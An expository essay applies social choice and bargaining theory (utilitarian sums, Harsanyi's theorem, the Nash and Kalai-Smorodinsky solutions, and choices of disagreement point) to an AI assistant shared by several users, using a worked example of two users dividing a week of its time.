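# Bargaining and egalitarian objectives for an AI assistant shared by several people

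## One assistant, several users: what an objective has to decide

An AI assistant often acts for several people at once. Housemates share a scheduling assistant, a research team shares a software agent, and a single language model answers millions of people who disagree about what makes a good answer. When these people want different things, the assistant cannot give each of them what they would choose alone, so its designers need a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. The usual rule is to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Its main rivals come from bargaining theory, which studies what outcome the people could agree on, and from egalitarian ethics, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. Economists and philosophers have argued over such rules for more than two centuries, in the field now called social choice theory.

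Designers who don't choose a rule for resolving disagreements between people still end up with one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Developers fit one score per response to everybody's comparisons, and when people truly disagree, the fitting determines whose judgement prevails.

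### Utility, policy and welfare function

A *user* is any one of the people an assistant serves, often called a "principal" in the technical literature. A user's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. The standard way to obtain these numbers, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses the person's choices between gambles. If Ben is indifferent between a sure half-day of help and a coin flip between a full day and none, the half-day's utility is midway between those of a full day and no help. If his choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, a single utility function accounts for all of them, in that he always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

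That function has no natural units. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out, it is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply all of Ben's utilities by the same positive number, add any constant, and still describe his preferences correctly. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. A utility of 10 for Ana and 4 for Ben is therefore no evidence that Ana is better off. A claim that one user's level or gain is larger than another's is an *interpersonal comparison*, and it needs support from something other than the users' choices.

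The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities, one per user, that the assistant can bring about. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no user can do better without another doing worse. Efficiency is an easy requirement to accept, but it does little to settle whose interests the assistant should serve, since an assistant that works for Ana alone may be efficient. One way to choose among the efficient outcomes is to use a *welfare function*, a rule that turns the users' utilities into one number for the assistant to maximise. Two examples are the sum of the utilities and the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off user.

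Much of the work on shared assistants uses reinforcement learning, in which the assistant acts over many steps. Each step brings every user a *reward*, a number for how good that step was for them. The assistant's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed, and the *value* of a policy to a user is that user's expected total reward. A policy's values to all the users together form one point in the feasible set. Critch and Russell (2017) point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the assistant may toss a coin at the outset between two policies, each user's expected utility is the average of what the two policies offer. The feasible set therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every Pareto-efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the users' expected utilities. This result does not determine the weights, and choosing weights may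 not be enough to single out a compromise, so a dispute about fairness is not always just a dispute about weights.

### The assistance game with several people

The formal model closest to a shared assistant extends the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version, in which one human and one robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has reason to learn it and the human has reason to teach it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the game to N humans, each with a private reward function, and have the robot maximise a welfare function of all their rewards. They mention the sum and the minimum as candidates, then use the sum. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) also use the sum in a follow-up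 with the same main title. Both papers treat this choice as a working assumption and focus on the humans' incentives. Each human would prefer the robot to pursue their own reward rather than the total, so the game is no longer fully cooperative and a human may gain by misleading the robot. In a small grid world, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues computed one person's best demonstration for a robot that learns from everyone's pooled demonstrations, and found that it was not the honest one when the other person cared about different features of the grid.

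### Ana, Ben and the sum

Suppose an assistant divides one week between two users, spending a share x on Ana's tasks and the remaining 1 − x on Ben's. Ana's utility is 10x and Ben's is 4(1 − x), so a whole week is worth 10 to her and 4 to him, and no help is worth 0 to either. The feasible set is the line segment from (0, 4) to (10, 0), with Ana's utility written first. Every point on it is Pareto-efficient, because giving one user more time leaves less for the other.

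The sum of the two utilities is 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x, which is largest at x = 1, where Ana has the whole week and Ben has nothing. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, and he would still make the same choices among gambles. But the sum becomes 10x + 40(1 − x) = 40 − 30x, which is largest at x = 0, where Ben has the whole week.

Adjusting the weights does not make an even split, or any other compromise, the unique best outcome either. With a weight a on Ana's utility and b on Ben's, the weighted sum is highest when Ana gets the whole week if 10a is larger than 4b, and when Ben gets it if 10a is smaller. If the two are equal, every division of the week gives the same total.

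The all-or-nothing result arises partly because the utilities are linear. People usually get less out of the fortieth hour of help than out of the first. If the utilities were 10√x and 4√(1 − x), where x is Ana's share of the week, the sum would be largest at x = 25/29, which leaves Ben about 14%. The best split would still depend on the scale of the utilities, since multiplying Ben's by ten would move it to x = 1/17, or about 6% for Ana.

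### Why many still favour the sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took adding up utilities for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it. His theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), has three premises. Applied to an assistant, they are that each user's preferences over gambles fit expected utility theory, that the assistant's preferences do too, and that whenever all users prefer one gamble to another, so does the assistant. The assistant's utility must then be a fixed weighted sum of the users' utilities, plus a constant. The result is fairly robust, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the third premise, unanimity, lead to rules close to a weighted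 sum. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recount in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), he held that an impartial judge should choose as if equally likely to turn out to be any of the people affected. A judge equally likely to be Ana or Ben expects a utility of 5 if Ana has the whole week and only 3.5 if the two split it.

Anyone who rejects the weighted sum therefore has to reject a premise. The users must also agree about the probabilities, and in practice they quite often don't. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot's policy is to give Alice everything when the cake is red and Bob everything when it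 is green, each of them expects a utility of 27 given their own beliefs, against 20 for an even split. Both therefore prefer this policy, although one of them will get no cake. Yet no robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can carry it out. A Pareto-efficient robot has to shift its weights over time toward whoever predicted its observations better, which in effect settles a bet between the users.

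### Two complaints against the sum

Maximizing the sum can leave a user with nothing. A defender will answer that this is no defect when the numbers are truly comparable, because Ben loses less than Ana gains when an hour moves from him to her, and refusing to move it means counting her gain for less than his loss. One reply is that Ben is a separate person who gets none of Ana's gain, so if the assistant never works for him, he has no reason to agree to share it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop a similar view, that an AI system should follow standards each affected person could accept. They also describe a case where equal weighting does harm without any extreme numbers. If most of the people who label training data are insensitive to content that demeans a minority, a model trained on everyone's labels equally will probably cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most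 directly affected, perhaps even all of it to whoever objects most strongly.

The other complaint concerns the common scale. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates two easily confused kinds of comparison. Someone deciding which friend would enjoy a spare concert ticket most is comparing *differences* in utility, meaning how much each friend would gain. Asking which friend is worse off means comparing *levels*. Adding utilities requires a common unit, so that differences are comparable, but no common zero. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but multiplying them by ten reverses the choice. Maxmin, the rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off user, requires comparable levels.

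One way to get a common unit is to impose it. In one of their models, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over the available options add up to 1. Another convention gives each user's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects this kind of scaling with the view that welfare is the satisfaction of desires, and warns of trouble with expensive tastes and with people who have adapted their desires to what they can get. Under the 0-to-1 convention, Ana's and Ben's utilities become x and 1 − x, which sum to 1 whatever the assistant does. Maximising total utility gave Ana the week with the original numbers and Ben the week with the tenfold numbers, but with these numbers all the options tie. The result depends on the scaling convention, which the objective "maximise total utility" does not specify.

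Harsanyi answers that we can estimate other people's gains, though imperfectly, from their circumstances and psychology. He thinks economists and philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of doing this for ordinary pleasures and calamities, but he concedes that it may be insurmountable in cases such as the enjoyment devotees report from very esoteric abstract art. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more doubtful, holding that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. Harsanyi's position seems reasonable for two housemates who know each other's lives well. It helps much less when a system can observe only its users' choices, because choices do not determine the unit of each user's utility.

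Avoiding comparisons between users' utilities also limits which objectives a designer can use. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns ways of ranking three or more outcomes for a group. The economist Amartya Sen showed that it still holds when each person has a full utility function, if utilities cannot be compared between people. In that setting, no rule can rank outcomes consistently for every possible set of users, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes by the utilities in those two alone, and avoid making one user a dictator. A designer must either allow some comparison between users or give up one of these conditions.

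### Three questions for any objective

Every objective for a shared assistant contains an answer to each of the following, whether or not its designers meant to give one.

1. From what zero do gains count? In the example, zero was a week without help. If Ben could have arranged help worth 1 to him elsewhere, his gain from the shared assistant would be 4(1 − x) − 1. The constant makes no difference to the sum. It matters a great deal to any rule that multiplies gains or gives extra weight to small ones.

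2. On what scale? A designer can defend a common unit on evidence about the users, impose one by convention, or look for a rule whose choice stays the same when someone multiplies one user's utilities by ten.

3. How much priority do the worse-off get? The sum gives them none beyond what diminishing returns already bring about, and maxmin gives them all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate family, called prioritarian, that adds up each user's utility raised to a power r between 0 and 1, so that a unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. These rules need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. With r = 1/2 and the original numbers, Ben gets two-sevenths of the week, where the sum gave him nothing; maximising the product of the two utilities gives him half, and maxmin gives him five-sevenths.

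## The Nash bargaining solution

Maximising the product of Ana's and Ben's utilities gives each of them half of the week, whatever scales their utilities are on. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the best split doesn't change. The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He listed a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that maximising the product of the two people's gains is the only rule that meets them all.

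### The problem and the axioms

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a *disagreement point*, the pair of utilities the users get if they reach no agreement. For now, let Ana's and Ben's disagreement point be (0, 0), a week with no help, though this choice is open to dispute. Nash requires the feasible set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and coin tosses ensure this. If the assistant can also toss coins to decide whether to help at all, the line from (0, 4) to (10, 0) becomes one side of a filled triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). Nash also assumes that the set is bounded and includes its edges, that both people could gain from an agreement, and that they are fully rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well.

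A *solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from every such problem. In modern form, Nash's conditions on the rule are four axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome when another feasible outcome is better for both users.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two users' utilities leaves the problem unchanged, the rule gives both the same utility.
- Invariance: changing the scale or the zero of one user's utility changes the numbers but not the outcome they describe.
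- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable, but the one the rule picked is still there and the disagreement point has not moved, the rule picks it again.

Nash took efficiency to express each person's wish to get as much as possible, and symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He did not list invariance as a separate assumption, because he treated a utility function as only a description of someone's choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore (1988) defends invariance on the same ground in *Social Contract II*. Utility numbers only represent the users' preferences, so a prediction about how they will bargain should not depend on which of several equivalent scales we use.

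The *Nash bargaining solution* is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. It picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben the product is 10x × 4(1 − x) = 40x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2, where the utilities are (5, 2). Doubling Ana's utility changes the product to 80x(1 − x), which is still largest at x = 1/2. She gets the same half of the week, although her utility is now 10 instead of 5. On the original scale, if the assistant had to spend the whole week working for one of them, the solution would be a fair coin toss, with the same expected utilities of 5 and 2.

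Nash's example shows how maximizing the product of the gains differs from maximizing their sum when the utility scales are fixed. Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

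### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

In Ana and Ben's case, three of the axioms are enough to determine the solution. By invariance, we can measure Ana's utility in units of 5 and Ben's in units of 2. The triangle's corners are then (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so swapping the users leaves it unchanged. Symmetry therefore requires equal utilities, and efficiency requires a point on the outer edge, which leaves only (1, 1). In the original units this is (5, 2).

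Most feasible sets do not become symmetric when we rescale them, so Nash needs the independence axiom for these sets. His proof for two users goes as follows.

1. Set both users' disagreement utilities to 0 and find the feasible point with the largest product. There is only one. If two different points tied for the largest product, the point midway between them would have a larger one, and convexity makes the midpoint feasible.

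2. Rescale each user's utility so that this point becomes (1, 1). Rescaling multiplies all products by the same number, so (1, 1) still has the largest.

3. No feasible point now has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, (1 + a, 1 + b), with a + b above zero. By convexity, we could move from (1, 1) a small fraction t of the way toward it and stay in the feasible set. The product there would be 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab, which is above 1 when t is small enough. That contradicts step 2.

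4. Draw a large square that contains the whole feasible set, has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2, and is symmetric between the users. If everything in the square were feasible, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1).

5. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). By independence, the rule must pick (1, 1) from the real set too. Undoing the rescaling gives the point with the largest product of gains.

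Critics of the solution usually object to the last step. It uses a larger, imaginary set of options to settle the choice among the real ones, which assumes that the shape of the unchosen options has no bearing on what is reasonable.

### More users, and unequal ones

With n users, the solution maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ), where uᵢ is user i's utility and dᵢ is that user's disagreement utility. If n users with linear utilities divide a week of the assistant's time, and each has utility 0 without help, each user gets 1/n of the week.

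A larger group also allows a different defence of the product rule. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents who cannot communicate, prefers an axiom due to the economist Terje Lensberg, which can replace independence. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third user, Cara, have each received a third of the week. Cara takes her third and leaves, and Ana and Ben reconsider how to divide the rest. Lensberg's axiom requires them to arrive at the same division as before. The product rule satisfies the axiom because fixing Cara's gain fixes one factor, and whatever maximised the whole product must also maximise the product of the remaining factors. For an assistant with many users, this seems a more natural requirement than independence, because it prevents two users from changing the division between them by renegotiating on their own.

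Dropping symmetry gives the weighted form, in which each user's gain has a positive exponent αᵢ and the exponents add up to 1. Binmore reports a result by the economist Alvin Roth that any rule satisfying invariance and independence, and guaranteeing that both users gain something, must have this form and is therefore efficient. In the running example, the weighted solution gives Ana the share x = α of the week, where α is her exponent. A designer who thinks Ana should count double, perhaps because she speaks for a household of two, can set α to 2/3, which gives her two-thirds of the week. Doubling her weight in a sum of utilities would either give her the whole week or make no difference.

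### The weights implied by the product

Every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, and step 3 of the proof gives the weights for the Nash solution. In the original units, the bound of 2 on the sum of utilities becomes u₁/5 + u₂/2 ≤ 2. The solution therefore maximises the sum that weights each user's utility by 1 divided by that user's gain, here 1/5 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben. Equivalently, no feasible change from the solution can raise one user's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

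If Ana's share is x, the sum with these weights is 10x/5 + 4(1 − x)/2 = 2x + 2 − 2x, which is 2 for every x. An assistant that maximised this sum could give either user the whole week and score as well as with an even split. Weights in any other ratio would give one user the whole week, so on this straight frontier no fixed weighted sum singles out the compromise (5, 2).

If help has diminishing returns, maximizing the weighted sum does give the compromise. With utilities 10√x and 4√(1 − x), Nash's solution is again x = 1/2, where the gains are about 7.07 and 2.83. The sum weighted by 1/7.07 and 1/2.83 has its only maximum at the same point. But the weights depend on the gains at the solution, so the designer has to solve the bargaining problem before calculating them.

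One could instead set the weights in advance by a convention, such as scaling everyone's utilities to have equal variance. Treutlein argues against this with a game between two players who each have two actions and whose utilities already have equal variance. Without any compromise both players would get 0, but the outcome with the highest sum gives the first player −1 and the second 3, so the first player has no reason to take part. The Nash solution rules this out because it is restricted to outcomes in which no user falls below the disagreement point.

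### When Ben can use only half the week

Now suppose Ben has only half a week's worth of tasks. Extra time is no use to him, so his utility cannot exceed 2. The Nash solution is still (5, 2), because this limit removes other outcomes but leaves that one available.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution, which does respond to the cap. Each user's largest gain is the most they can gain while the other gets at least the disagreement utility. The solution is the efficient outcome at which both users receive the same fraction of their largest gains. Without the cap, the largest gains are 10 for Ana and 4 for Ben, and both can have half, which gives (5, 2) again. With the cap, they are 10 and 2. If Ana's share is x, she receives a fraction x of her largest gain and Ben receives 4(1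 − x)/2 of his. These fractions are equal when x = 2/3, which gives utilities of about (6.67, 1.33).

Nash gave a reason to stay at (5, 2). If two people would settle on an outcome with all the options open, they should be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some bargains they wouldn't have made anyway. The cap leaves Ana and Ben in the same position as such an agreement would. Ben can add that an hour of help is worth as much to him as before, up to the half-week he was already getting.

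Ana complains that Ben now gets the most he could get, while she gets only half of the most she could. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on a bargaining rule stated in terms of concessions. For two people, it is equivalent to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. At (5, 2) Ana gives up half of her largest possible gain and Ben gives up nothing, whereas at (6.67, 1.33) each gives up a third. Gauthier held that people cannot expect a rational person to make a concession that they would not be willing to make themselves. Binmore objects that Gauthier first uses "concession" for the fraction in his formula, then for something more complex that he does not examine closely enough.

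Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with *monotonicity*. Suppose that new options appear, that each user's largest possible gain stays the same, and that for any utility Ana might demand, Ben can now have at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that Ben not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. In another week, the assistant can work for Ana alone, worth (10, 0), for Ben alone, worth (0, 4), or on a shared project worth (7.5, 3), and it can choose among these by lottery. Both solutions pick the shared project. Then a second shared project becomes possible, worth (10, 2.8). The Nash solution switches to it, which lowers Ben's utility by 0.2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery worth about (7.69, 3.08), so both users gain.

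Binmore answers that a better bargaining position does not always bring a better bargain, and that standard models of negotiation contain counterexamples. This is a good reply about bargainers, but it would do little to satisfy Ben after the upgrade. No rule with the usual background properties can satisfy both independence and monotonicity. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* recounts that, among such rules, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

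Treutlein also objects to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose three users divide a surplus of 1, and two of them want exactly the same thing, so each gains whatever the other gains. Equal fractions mean that half of the surplus goes to the shared goal and half to the third user. Treutlein thinks this is wrong because two people want the shared goal. The Nash solution maximises t²(1 − t), where t is the shared goal's part of the surplus, so it gives that goal two-thirds.

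The capped example also points to a practical difference for an assistant that relies on what its users tell it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ben's share of the week drops from a half to a third when he admits that he has only half a week of work, so he gains by claiming he could use the whole week. Under the Nash solution, he has no reason to hide the cap, although he may have reason to misreport other things.

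### Alternating offers

The axioms describe an agreement but not the negotiation that leads to it. Nash later proposed to connect the two by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each side pursues its own interest. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the research that followed. The best-known game from that research is one that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982.

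Ana proposes a division of the week. If Ben accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, some time passes and he makes a proposal, which Ana can accept or refuse, and they keep alternating until someone accepts. An agreement one round later is worth only a fraction δ of what it would be worth now, and never agreeing is worth 0. The analysis ignores empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

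Let x be Ana's share when she makes the proposal and y her share when Ben makes it. Ana offers Ben just enough that he gains nothing by waiting, so 4(1 − x) = δ × 4(1 − y). Ben does the same for her, so 10y = δ × 10x. The 4 and the 10 cancel, and the solution is x = 1/(1 + δ). Ana, who moves first, gets about 52.6% of the week if δ is 0.9 and about 50.25% if δ is 0.99. As the rounds become shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches one half, as in the Nash solution.

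Binmore gives a short argument for why this happens with other feasible sets too. Let the utilities be (a, b) when Ana proposes and (a′, b′) when Ben does. The reasoning about waiting gives b = δb′ and a′ = δa, so ab and a′b′ both equal δab′, which means the two proposals have the same Nash product. As δ approaches 1, the two proposals merge into a single efficient point. The product is largest there because a curve of constant product touches the edge of the feasible set at that point without crossing it.

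If one user is more impatient than the other, the limit is the weighted solution, with each user's exponent inversely proportional to their discount rate. If Ben's discount rate is twice Ana's, she gets two-thirds of the week. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, also analyse a version in which the users hurry because talks might break down rather than because they are impatient. This version also leads to the Nash solution, provided the modeller chooses the disagreement point and the utilities to match the reason for hurrying.

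The economist Hervé Moulin designed a bargaining game that yields the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead of the Nash solution. The players first bid probabilities, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other player accepts, a referee runs a lottery that carries out the proposal with the winning probability and otherwise leaves both players at the disagreement point. Binmore dismisses the game as unnatural, asking where the referee came from and what makes the players obey the rules. His objection is weaker for a shared assistant, which could run such a lottery itself.

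Models of negotiation also provide less support for the solution in larger groups. Rasmusen (2020) observes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms extend to any number of people, but that no model of bargaining among more than two self-interested people has become standard. He proposes a model in which each person chooses how tough to be, and toughness risks a breakdown. Each of n people then gets a 1/n share. For now, a designer who applies the solution to fifty users has to rely mainly on the axioms.

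### Imposing the outcome

An assistant that computes the Nash solution decides for Ana and Ben instead of letting them negotiate, and a theory of what they would have negotiated may not justify its decision. Binmore defends the solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, but he agrees with its critics that it has "no merit as an ethical concept". He thinks ethical decisions require comparing people's utilities, which Nash's axioms rule out.

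A prediction of this kind can still be a reason to impose the outcome. If the users would otherwise spend hours haggling, the assistant can save them the trouble, and if they are free to stop sharing the assistant, they have less reason to leave when it gives them roughly what they could have negotiated. But an accurate prediction would reflect the effects of impatience and fear. Suppose that Ana's utility is still 10x, while Ben's is 4√(1 − x), so that he prefers a sure half-week to a coin toss for the whole week. The Nash solution then gives Ana two-thirds of the week and Ben one-third. In a negotiation this makes sense, since Ben will accept less to avoid the risk of a breakdown, and Rasmusen finds in his own model that more risk-averse people get less. When the assistant imposes the split, there is no breakdown to fear. Ben's smaller share could still be justified on the grounds that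 he gets most of his benefit from the first few hours and so needs fewer of them, but only if his utility function measures how much he benefits from help, and not merely how much he dislikes gambling.

Symmetry also changes meaning, since Nash used it to describe two equally skilled bargainers. A designer who gives equal exponents to a patient user and an impatient one is no longer predicting the bargain they would reach, so the designer must defend equal treatment on moral grounds.

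In *Fair Bargains*, the economist Marco Mariotti defends the Nash solution as a rule for arbitrators. He agrees with Binmore that independence is not a convincing requirement of fairness, and he replaces it with a very weak test. An outcome fails the test if another feasible outcome is better for both users, or would be if the users' utilities in that other outcome were swapped. Mariotti's arbitrator believes that the users' gains are comparable in principle but has no way of finding the right scale. He proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never selects an outcome that fails the test, whatever the true scale is.

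The capped example shows how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can fail. Suppose Ana's utilities must be multiplied by 0.28 to be comparable with Ben's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is then about (1.87, 1.33), and the Nash outcome is (1.4, 2). The better-off user has 2 in the Nash outcome instead of 1.87, and the worse-off user has 1.4 instead of 1.33, so anyone who doesn't care which user is Ana should prefer the Nash outcome.

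This protects against a fairly narrow kind of mistake, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome fails the test in this way only if the multiplier is between about 0.267 and 0.3. At most other scales, the test doesn't determine which of the two is fairer. It also doesn't rule out maximising the sum or maxmin when the scale is known. Mariotti's case for the Nash solution therefore applies to an assistant that can observe its users' choices and has almost no other evidence about how much they gain. He thinks an arbitrator who knows how the gains compare should use that knowledge.

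## The disagreement point: what counts as no agreement

The calculations for Ana and Ben have so far used (0, 0) as the disagreement point, which represents a week in which the assistant helps neither of them. Suppose instead that Ana would have a utility of 4 without an agreement, while Ben would still have 0. The Nash solution then maximises (10x − 4) × 4(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7. Ana gets 7 instead of 5 and Ben gets 1.2 instead of 2, although the assistant can do no more than before and both users want the same things as before.

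When utilities are linear, the solution is easy to find. It first gives each person the share of the week that would yield their disagreement utility, then divides the rest equally. For Ana, whose disagreement utility is 4, the initial share is 0.4. If the initial shares are a for Ana and b for Ben, Ana's final share is (1 + a − b)/2. A designer who can choose the disagreement point can therefore produce any division of the week. Nash's axioms don't help with this choice, because they apply only once the point is fixed.

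A benefit counts toward the disagreement point only if the user gives it up by agreeing. If Ana has a second assistant that she will keep using, it adds the same amount to her utility with or without an agreement, so it changes neither her gain from sharing nor the split.

### What the users might fall back on

The simplest fallback is no assistant, which assumes that users who lost the shared assistant would not turn to anything else. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and the week is split evenly. This somewhat favors Ben, because it ignores any alternatives that Ana has and he lacks.

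For many people, a more realistic fallback is a separate assistant for each user. Critch raises this alternative in his work on negotiable reinforcement learning, where parties who dislike the terms of a joint system could build their own. Suppose Ana can pay for a basic assistant that is worth 4 to her after its cost, and Ben can't afford one. The disagreement point is then (4, 0), and Ana gets 70% of the shared assistant's week. This fallback favours users who have money or whose tasks a cheap system handles well. It can also make sharing pointless. If both could buy assistants half as useful as the shared one, they would have (5, 2) without sharing, and no division of the shared assistant's week would be better for both.

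A designer who assumes that each user has a claim to half of the assistant's time might instead use an equal split as the disagreement point. That also gives (5, 2). If the assistant can only take turns, this is Pareto-efficient, so the users have nothing to bargain over and the Nash solution is to keep the equal split. But if the assistant could also do a shared project that gives them (7.5, 3), as in an earlier example, both users would prefer it, and the Nash solution is to do the project.

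Drawing one user at random to decide how the assistant spends the week assumes that users have an equal claim to control of the assistant, rather than to its time. As with the coin toss described earlier, the expected utilities are (5, 2), which leaves nothing to bargain over. But the draw and an equal split differ if Ben has only half a week of tasks. An equal split still gives him 2. If he wins the draw, he uses half the week and leaves the rest to Ana, so the expected utilities are 7.5 for her and 1 for him. The draw therefore favours whoever can use more of the assistant's time. It is also inefficient when help has diminishing returns. With utilities of 10√x and 4√(1 − x), the draw still gives (5, 2), whereas half a week each would give about (7.07, 2.83).

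Another fallback is what would happen if each user independently sent the assistant the requests that suit them best. Game theorists would look for a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. (This is named after the same Nash but is separate from his bargaining solution.) Suppose that at equilibrium the assistant loses 40% of the week switching between competing requests, and that Ana gets 40% of the week to Ben's 20% because she sends requests faster. The disagreement point is then (4, 0.8), and the Nash solution gives Ana 60% of the week. Using this fallback assumes that being quick or persistent is a legitimate source of advantage.

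Using the equilibrium as the disagreement point can also protect benefits that a user receives only because the others have failed to cooperate. Treutlein describes three people who get (5, 5, 15) at equilibrium. All three could agree on (6, 6, 17), but the first two could get 8 each by coordinating between themselves, which would leave the third with 5. No feasible outcome gives the third person at least 15 and the other two at least 8, so any agreement that gives everyone at least their equilibrium payoff also gives the first two a reason to leave it and coordinate between themselves. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point.

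Measuring gains from each user's worst possible outcome avoids predictions about what the users would do, but it favours users to whom nothing terrible could happen. With Ana and Ben the worst outcomes are 0 and 0, which changes nothing. Suppose the assistant could also delete Ana's files, which nobody wants and which would give her −10. Measured from (−10, 0), the product of the gains is (10x + 10) × 4(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0. Ben gets the whole week, because keeping Ana's files already counts as a gain of 10 for her.

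Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies problems that come with no disagreement outcome. He extends Nash's axioms to rules that choose a solution and a reference point together, and finds that the axioms lead to choosing the pair that maximises the Nash product. For Ana and Ben, the reference is (0, 0) and the solution is (5, 2). But a lower reference makes the product larger, so the rule seems to have the same weakness as the worst-case baseline if the feasible outcomes include deleting Ana's files.

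Another possible disagreement point for a language model is its behaviour before developers train it on people's feedback. Measuring gains from there cancels the arbitrary zero of a learned reward. It also assumes that the earlier model is a neutral starting point, which it probably isn't, because the text it learned from serves some people better than others. If that model already gives Ana the equivalent of 40% of the week and gives Ben nothing he values, she again ends up with the equivalent of 70%. The calculation is the same as when she could buy her own assistant, but here her advantage comes from what happened to be in the training data.

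### Leaving and waiting

The (4, 0) example leaves open when Ana would receive her 4, which matters in alternating-offers models like those in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways people can fail to agree. Someone may leave and take the best alternative elsewhere, which economists call an *outside option*. An event beyond anyone's control may end the talks. Or the talks may go on forever, in a deadlock.

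Suppose Ana would get 4 by leaving to buy her own assistant, and both users get 0 while the talks continue. When Ana considers an offer from Ben, she can accept it, wait and make a counter-offer, or leave. Ben has to offer her at least as much as the better of waiting and leaving. She can expect about 5 from waiting, because the users would split the week evenly without outside options, and she gets 4 from leaving. Her threat to leave is therefore a bluff that Ben can ignore, and the outcome remains (5, 2).

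If her outside option were worth 7, leaving would be better for her than waiting, and Ben would have to offer her 7 but no more. Ana would then get 70% of the week, and Ben would get a utility of 1.2. Entering 7 as her disagreement utility in the Nash product would instead give her 85% of the week. Under the outside-option reading, Ana's alternative sets a minimum for her utility, which matters only if it is above what she would get anyway. If both users' alternatives are better than their bargaining outcomes, they do not agree.

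What the users receive while they argue has a much larger effect. Suppose the assistant keeps following its old settings until Ana and Ben agree on new ones, and the old settings give her 40% of every week and him nothing. Waiting then hurts Ana less, and her correct disagreement utility is 4, so the Nash solution gives her 70%. Binmore and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wage talks during a strike, where the relevant payoffs are what each side receives while the strike lasts. An assistant's designer usually chooses what it does by default during a dispute, and so has a lot of control over what the users agree to.

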